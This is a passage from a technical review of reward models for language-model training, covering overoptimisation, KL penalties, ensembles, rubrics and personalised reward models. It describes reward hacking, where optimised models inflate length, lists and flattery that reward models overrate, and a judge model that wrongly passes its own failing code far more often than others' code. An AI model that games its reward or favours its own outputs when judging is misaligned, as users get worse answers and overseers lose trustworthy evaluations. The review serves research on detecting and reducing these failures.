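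Pref-LaMP is better at exposing circular evaluation than at measuring personal taste. The rejected title belongs to a different paper, so a model can often rule it out as off topic, which is probably why a global model reaches 85%. Putting a user's past examples in the prompt worked best, but there was no comparison with examples from other users, so the gain may partly come from showing the model what an academic title looks like.

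Despite these results, ranking accuracy may be useful for other kinds of optimisation. Reward-guided decoding has to score unfinished text, while most reward models learn from complete responses. In the DPO experiment by Frick and colleagues, which used complete responses, accuracy on human votes did predict results.

### Limiting divergence

The most common remedy is a penalty on KL divergence. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) shows why weakening it is risky. If λ is the penalty's weight (β in the DPO formula) and r is a response's reward, the optimal model multiplies the response's original probability by e^(r/λ) and rescales. If the reward model overrates a response by 1 point, the response's probability relative to other responses is therefore e^(1/λ) times what it should be. That factor is about 2.7 when λ is 1, but about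 22,000 when λ is 0.1.

A KL penalty limits over-optimisation but doesn't make the score more accurate. Gao and colleagues found that it worked like stopping training early, since the penalty didn't raise the gold reward at a given divergence. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, likewise concludes that less optimisation pressure doesn't fix an unreliable reward.

Soft best-of-N weakens selection by picking a response at random, with higher-scoring responses more likely to be picked. If each response is weighted by e^r, where r is its reward score, then G is picked 51% of the time, C 19% and E 13% among the eight necklace answers used to illustrate pair construction. HedgeTune, an algorithm by Khalaf and colleagues, finds the best selection strength, but it requires true rewards for a sample of responses.

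HedgeTune relies on a theorem that true quality changes direction at most once as selection gets stronger. This holds if average true quality rises with the score up to some point and then falls. It can't hold for every pattern of errors, because if quality rises and falls several times as the score increases, it can also rise and fall several times as selection gets stronger.

The benefit of softer selection may also be small. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested it on models that control robots, with 75 candidate actions. No single setting was best for both completing tasks and avoiding safety violations under every type of error, and the paper calls the technique a modest mitigation.

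### Combining several reward models

Averaging several reward models reduces their independent errors. In the example with 16 samples, averaging five reward models raises the quality of the selected response from 1.25 to 1.61 if their errors are fully independent. If half of each model's error variance is shared, quality rises only to 1.40, and adding more models cannot raise it above 1.44.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested ensembles of five reward models in a set-up like that of Gao and colleagues, with 25% of the labels wrong. They scored responses by the ensemble's average score, its lowest score, or its average minus a penalty for disagreement between the models. With best-of-N and up to 12,500 samples, ensembles improved the final gold reward by up to about 75% over a single reward model. Using the average still led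 to overoptimisation with noisy labels, but the two more cautious rules avoided it.

In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules also needed a small KL penalty of 0.01. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large to prevent overoptimisation, and this larger penalty noticeably reduced the gain. Ensembles can need little extra compute. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) trained one network with three separate scoring layers, which also reduced the decline in gold reward.

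These results are probably too optimistic because a single gold model produced all the labels, so the proxies had no human biases to learn. Eisenstein and colleagues used human preference data and found more mixed results. They trained 25 reward models of each size, using five pretraining runs and five fine-tuning runs from each. The 25 models of a given size had nearly identical accuracy on ordinary test pairs, but two models from different pretraining runs disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 responses was best.

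This disagreement makes an ensemble useful. On summaries, best-of-64 with a single reward model beat the starting model 85.3% of the time. An ensemble whose members shared a pretraining run reached 87.3%, and one whose members came from five different pretraining runs reached 90%. Each reward model's zero point is arbitrary for each prompt, so taking the lowest or median score across models only makes sense if they share a zero point. Eisenstein and colleagues fixed this by adding a term to the loss that pulls the two scores in each pair toward a sum of zero.

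Even the best ensembles didn't stop models from exploiting features that every member overrated. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that as an ensemble grows, the result of optimising against it approaches the result of optimising against the members' shared average, including any bias in that average.

### Pessimism and fresh data

A pessimistic method assumes that a very high score may be wrong. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) make a response's weight grow in proportion to how far its score exceeds a threshold, instead of exponentially, so that one extreme score can't dominate the selection. They prove that best-of-N eventually gets worse with more samples, while their method's guaranteed level of quality holds for any number of samples.

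They compared the two on school maths problems, using up to 8,192 responses from Phi-3-Mini, a small language model. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy relative to a single response.

| Reward model | Best-of-N | Pessimistic method |
|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4B) | −5.6 | +0.9 |
| Gemma-RM (2B) | +4.1 | +5.6 |
| Llama-RM (3B) | +12.1 | +12.0 |
| ArmoRM (7B) | +13.1 | +12.4 |

Pessimism prevents a loss with the weakest reward model and makes little difference with the stronger ones. These results used the best level of pessimism, which a developer would have to find using problems with known answers.

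Developers can tackle the cause more directly by periodically collecting new judgements on the current model's responses and retraining the reward model on them, so that its training data includes the kinds of response it must now score. Gao and colleagues estimate that splitting reinforcement learning into k such rounds adds β·d·log k to the final gold reward. With β at 0.3 and d at 10, four rounds would add about 4.2 to a gain of 3.1. They didn't test this estimate, which assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up across rounds. Iterative DPO doesn't bring this benefit if the reward model that scores the new responses isn't retrained between rounds.

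### Variety and minority taste

Optimisation can make a feature much more common even when raters preferred it only slightly or not at all. Eisenstein and colleagues trained an assistant on helpfulness data in which about 8% of both the chosen and the rejected responses contained lists. After reinforcement learning, about 50% of the assistant's responses did. Summaries doubled in length, although the summaries that raters preferred were only slightly longer than the others. Ensembles of reward models had the same problem, because all their members gave higher scores to responses with these features. Pooled fine-tuning in PRISM-X also made responses longer and more flattering.

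A minority loses out even when the reward model makes no errors. With the 60–40 split over the necklace answers, an accurate score puts the long answer 0.41 ahead. If the starting model writes each half the time, the formula with e^(r/λ) gives these results:

| Price of divergence (λ) | Share of long answers after optimisation |
|---|---|
| No optimisation | 50% |
| 1 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 88% |
| 0.1 | 98% |

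Best-of-16 would return the short answer only if all 16 samples were short, which happens once in 65,536 tries.

Always giving the long answer is an improvement by the usual measure, because it satisfies 60% of users, while a random 60–40 mix gives people their preferred answer only 52% of the time. But the other 40% of users now almost never get the answer they want, however strongly they want it.

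Most of the remedies don't help users who prefer the short answer. More data, larger reward models and ensembles all estimate the same 60–40 split more precisely, so they make the model favour the long answer more reliably. Limiting divergence from the starting model preserves some of that model's variety, but this may not match what users want. So far, these conclusions rest on the formula rather than on experiments, since Eisenstein and colleagues counted lists and measured lengths but didn't check which users were worse off.

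## What can be used in place of a single reward score?

A single score can't show whether a response won because it was correct, long, or suited to one user. Alternatives that measure these separately include human ratings of individual attributes, written checklists, automatic correctness checks, and reward models that take a stated goal or a user's history as input. Most still depend on the taste of a group of raters or on a language model acting as judge.

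### Rating attributes separately

Raters for the HelpSteer2 dataset scored each response from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) added direct comparisons of the same responses. For each pair, three to five raters said which response was better and by how much, and wrote down their reasons.

Separate ratings can distinguish quality from length. *HelpSteer2* (2024), which introduced the dataset, reports that helpfulness had a correlation of only 0.06 with verbosity and 0.08 with response length. But helpfulness had a correlation of 0.94 with correctness, so those two ratings measure almost the same thing. This may be because raters reasonably find wrong answers unhelpful, or because an overall impression affects both ratings. A reward model trained on all five attributes also scored slightly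 lower on RewardBench than one trained on helpfulness alone (92.4 against 93.0).

The written reasons suggest that style mattered little. In an earlier version of the paper, *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), a language model classified the reasons and found stylistic factors in only 5.9% of them. This is weak evidence, since a rater who likes long answers can easily describe one as more complete.

Ratings like these are expensive, and raters often disagree. Agreement on the comparisons was 0.49, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Wang and colleagues kept the three most similar judgements of each pair and dropped the 10% of pairs where even those were far apart, which raised agreement to 0.84. Removing outliers is bound to raise agreement, and it discards minority tastes along with careless labels.

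Language models are cheaper than human raters but less reliable on correctness. *BoRP* (2026) compares five automatic methods, whose correlations with the human HelpSteer2 ratings ranged from 0.45 to 0.70 for verbosity and from 0.28 to 0.55 for correctness.

### Rubrics and correctness checks

A rubric is a list of criteria for judging a response. A judge, usually a language model, decides whether the response meets each one, and the score is the weighted share that it meets:

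score = (w_1 z_1 + … + w_m z_m) / (w_1 + … + w_m)

Here z_j is 1 if the response meets criterion j and 0 if not, and w_j is that criterion's weight. Suppose a rubric for the necklace question has three criteria: the answer names something that should decide the choice (weight 3), mentions the difference in price (2), and is under 100 words (1). If the long answer meets the first two and the short answer meets the first and third, the long answer scores 0.83 and the short one 0.67. Anyone who thinks length shouldn't count can delete the third criterion, which changes the scores to 1 and 0.6.

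*Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that verdicts on a rubric's criteria determine which response wins, but knowing which response won doesn't reveal the verdicts. *Open Rubric System* (2026) lets people edit the criteria and combines the verdicts outside the judge model. A reward model's preference for length is much harder to find and remove than a rubric's.

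A program can check some criteria without a judge, for example by running unit tests, comparing a final number with an answer key, or confirming that a response contains no commas. Style and taste don't affect the results of such checks, but the checks need tests or an answer key, and they treat all correct answers as equally good.

Outcome checks can be poor at selecting training pairs. In *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Hong and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer questions about images, using pairs of its own responses. Selecting pairs by final outcome lowered the model's average on three benchmarks from 81.1 to 75.8, while selecting them with a rubric that also gave credit for relevant facts and intermediate steps raised it to 82.7. They attribute this to outcome checks missing differences in completeness and reasoning. However, Cai and colleagues improved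 coding models with pairs labelled by unit tests, so correctness labels aren't always harmful.

Someone also has to write the rubric, and small choices can affect the results. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) reports that detailed rubrics help with reasoning tasks but can hurt on coding tasks if they include irrelevant criteria. The order of the criteria or minor differences in wording can also change a judge's verdicts. *RLBFF* (2025) extracts its criteria from people's written feedback, which at least ties them to what raters mentioned.

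A fixed rubric can also become outdated as the model learns to make mistakes that the rubric doesn't cover. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) adds criteria during training by comparing new responses. This improved results by up to 8 percentage points over human-written rubrics alone.

Even a good rubric doesn't remove the judge's biases. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, had 12 models judge their own responses and each other's. In the coding test, each criterion was a unit test, and the judge had to decide whether the program would pass it. GPT-5's verdicts were 97% accurate overall, but it was 20 times as likely to wrongly pass its own failing programs as those of unrelated models.

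On HealthBench, a medical benchmark with more subjective criteria, self-preference changed models' scores by up to 10 points. Criteria about communication were more vulnerable than those about accuracy. In an instruction-following test, a majority vote among judges from five model families reduced the bias but didn't eliminate it. A rubric is therefore likely to help only partly when the same model writes and judges the responses.

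### Teaching a reward model to ignore irrelevant features

Another approach keeps the single score but changes the training data. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, developed a method called Crome, which adds two kinds of pairs:

1. A language model lists the attributes that should determine quality, such as accuracy, then rewrites an answer to make one of them better or worse. The better version becomes the chosen response.
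2. The method takes two existing answers, attaches them to an unrelated question, and labels the pair a tie.

If Δ is the score gap between two tied answers, the loss on the pair is

−½ [log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)]

where σ is the logistic function. This loss is lowest when Δ is zero. If both necklace answers appear under a question about income tax, neither is any use, so a reward model that still scores the longer one higher gets a larger loss. The advantage is that nobody has to list the irrelevant features in advance.

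Crome scored 85.5 on RewardBench with a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model and the usual Bradley–Terry loss, compared with 83.5 for an earlier data-augmentation method and 79.1 for ordinary training. Nearly all of the gain over the earlier method came from safety. Crome scored 0.9 points lower than that method on chat and 3.3 points lower on difficult chat pairs, which are the closest to ordinary questions of quality. A version of Crome that compares two responses directly was more accurate than the earlier method on 21 of 23 kinds of altered text, such as paraphrases and added irrelevant material.

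Generating the extra pairs takes work, but scoring a response afterwards takes no more than before. The main weakness is that a language model determines what counts as quality, so its preferences can enter the training data. Its edits can also change more than one attribute, since a clearer answer is often longer. The tied pairs train the reward model to ignore length when both answers are useless, but it may not do so when both are relevant.

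### Stating the context or principle

Some preferences reverse when the circumstances change, so no fixed score can be right in every case. *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (Pitis, Xiao and colleagues) introduces the reasonable preference reversal (RPR) datasets, which are built from such cases. In one example, the task is to write an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. The first response is better if the essay should include nutritional facts and history, and the second if it should cover the economic impact on the food industry.

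Each pair appears once with each context, so a model that doesn't see the context can only be about 50% accurate, as in RMGAP. An ordinary 7B reward model was 86.7% accurate when given the context as a short criterion, and fine-tuning on RPR raised this to 98.5%.

In practice, a system often has to guess the context. Let Δ_c be the true utility gap between two responses in the real context c, and let Δ̂_c and Δ̂_g be the gaps that the model predicts for the real context and for a guessed one. Then

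|Δ_c − Δ̂_g| ≤ |Δ_c − Δ̂_c| + |Δ̂_c − Δ̂_g|

The first term on the right is the model's error when it knows the context, and the second is the effect of guessing the context wrongly. Stating the context removes only the second term.

Pitis and colleagues used five invented user profiles to test how much accuracy drops when a user's profile must be inferred. The fine-tuned model predicted these users' choices with 80% accuracy when it had the profile, 76% when GPT-4 Turbo inferred the profile from 32 choices, 64% when the profile was inferred from two choices, and 53% with no profile. GPT-4 Turbo also generated the dataset and made the users' choices, so real people would probably be harder to predict.

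Models can also ignore the context. When instructed to score bad responses higher, the ordinary 7B reward model still agreed with the original Chatbot Arena vote on 65% of pairs. Fine-tuning lowered agreement only to 52%, although it should fall well below 50% for a model that followed the instruction.

*RewardAnything* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) presents a model that takes a written principle and a list of responses, reasons about them in text, and then scores and ranks the responses. With a principle that put accuracy ahead of presentation, the model got 84.4% on the hard condition of RM-Bench, where the wrong answer has the more elaborate style, and 85.3% when the styles matched. The 8B Skywork-Reward-V2 model gets 86.5% on the hard condition without a principle, so better training data can reduce style bias just as well. The benefit of a principle is that users can change it without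 retraining the model.

On a test with 50 new principles, RewardAnything was 81.9% accurate, compared with 71.3% for the language model it started from. Writing out its reasoning takes time, but without that step its accuracy falls to 73.9%. Another weakness is that the labels come from the consensus of four language models. Two people checked the test labels, but nobody checked the training labels, so RewardAnything may have learned any bias that the four models share.

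### Writing out a user's criteria

*P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin et al., 2026) applies the same idea to individuals. It trains a language model to read a user's past choices and any stated preferences, describe what the user seems to want in the current situation, and write weighted criteria before scoring the responses. The criteria can change with the question, so the same user can get short answers while driving and longer ones in casual conversation.

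On PersonalRewardBench, the filtered choices of real users, it did better than an ordinary reward model trained on everyone's choices:

| Model (8B) | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Three earlier personalised methods | 57–58% | 57–58% |
| Pooled Bradley–Terry model | 67.2% | 63.3% |
| P-GenRM | 72.7% | 65.3% |
| P-GenRM, averaging 24 sets of criteria | 75.9% | 68.1% |

The best result uses 24 sets, 16 from the user's own history and eight from similar users, so it requires far more computation per response. Using only the eight from similar users lowered accuracy to 66.9% and 57.7%, which suggests that the user's own history matters.

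However, P-GenRM writes out its reasoning and the pooled model doesn't, so part of P-GenRM's lead may come from better general judgement. The fairest baseline would be the same model trained without anyone's history. A smaller experiment on PRISM with OpenAI's o3 comes close to this comparison. o3's accuracy rose only from 62.4% with no user information to 64.0% when it first described the user from their history. *Personalized RewardBench* also found that giving fine-tuned reward models a user profile helped with some base models but not others.

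### Memory can make answers worse

Using what a chatbot knows about someone doesn't necessarily improve its answers. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared two answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories, one that used their personal memories and one that didn't. With ordinary instructions, people preferred the answer with memories 39% of the time and the one without 42%. When the instructions encouraged heavy use of memories, these figures were 35% and 49%.

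An 8B Skywork-Reward-V2 model, a general reward model, matched human preferences poorly. When given the memories, it scored the answer that used them higher in 81% of the pairs with a clear preference, while people preferred that answer in only 45%.

The memory-aware reward model compares the answers on 12 features, such as length, headings and whether assumptions about the user are justified. A language model proposes the features by examining people's choices, and logistic regression then learns a weight for each. On the 291 clear pairs, the reward model predicted the choices of people outside its training data with 72.8% accuracy. A language model given the criteria but no learned weights reached 59.6%, so the criteria aren't enough without weights for how much people care about each one.

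Headings and length had the two largest weights, ahead of anything to do with memory. The method shows this, but it can't separate usefulness from appearance. The weights are also the same for everyone, so the model learns how people in general want a chatbot to use their memories rather than what each person prefers.

The paper describes the 72.8% as approaching the limit set by people's own consistency, because participants who repeated a strong judgement three days later picked the same side 73.9% of the time. The real limit could be higher. If people pick their usual answer with probability p, two choices agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which equals 73.9% when p is about 85%. A perfect predictor could therefore be right about 85% of the time. This estimate is rough because only ten people repeated their judgements.

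### Auditing a general reward score

A general score is still cheaper than most of these alternatives, so many researchers will keep using one. Suppose a researcher has 5,000 choices by 250 users between responses with nearly equal scores. A personalised model trained on 4,000 of them predicts the other 1,000 with 64% accuracy, and the researcher wants to attribute the 14 points above guessing to personal taste. Five checks can test this claim. (All the numbers in this example are invented.)

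**1. Researchers can have people rate a sample of the matched pairs.** For example, raters who see neither the scores nor the users' choices compare the quality of the responses in 200 matched pairs and call 80 of the pairs ties. In the other 120, users chose the response that the raters thought was better 78 times, or 65% of the time, with a margin of error of 9 points. If matching had removed the quality differences, the expected figure would be 50%. Quality differences therefore remain, and the researcher should repeat the analysis on pairs that raters consider equal.

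**2. A second reward model.** The researcher scores the same pairs with a reward model trained on different data and divides each model's margins by their standard deviation to put them on a common scale. The second model's scores differ widely in 1,200 pairs, and users chose its higher-scoring response in 63% of those. The first model's scores probably don't reflect something that many people value, so the researcher should also repeat the analysis without these pairs. This check is much weaker if the two models share training data.

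**3. The researcher tests whether length predicts the residual.** They fit one length effect for all users, modeling the log-odds of choosing a response as a × log(its length / the other's length). If a is −0.9, users choose a response twice as long as the other only 35% of the time. The effect may reflect the score's length bias or its raters' tastes, and adding the same length term for everyone corrects for either. Headings and lists need the same test.

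**4. Compare with a pooled baseline.** The researcher trains the same kind of model on the same data and features, but without user identities. It gets 62%, so 12 of the 14 points didn't require knowing the user. The remaining two points are uncertain. Suppose the two models disagree on 100 test pairs and the personalised one is right on 60 of them. If the models were equally accurate, a split at least this uneven would still occur about 6% of the time.

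**5. Shuffling the users.** After training, the researcher gives each user the personal weights of someone else with a similar number of choices. Shuffling before training would be useless, because the model would learn the same weights under different names. Accuracy falls from 64% to 59%, so the weights depend on the user. However, the five-point drop overstates the benefit of personalisation, because another person's weights can make predictions worse than using no personal weights.

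*Is Personalized Modality Weighting Actually Personalized?* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case of this in video recommendation. Swapping users' weights lowered one method's accuracy by 4.6 points, but even without the swap, the method was 0.7 points worse than using one set of weights for everyone. Comparing a method with shared weights is therefore a better measure of the benefit of personalization than swapping users' weights.

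If a model reads a user's history instead of learning weights, researchers can test for personalization by swapping in other people's histories. *Less Is Personal* (2026) replaces a user's records with other people's, matched on task, topic, length and relevance to the question. Both sets should be about equally useful as general examples, so if the model does better with the user's own records, the improvement is more likely to come from personalization.

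If the audit finds no personal effect, the researcher should add an artificial preference to the data and rerun the audit, as Zheng et al. and Eldagla et al. did. If the audit misses an artificial preference of a realistic size, the original result may only mean that the data has too few choices per user.
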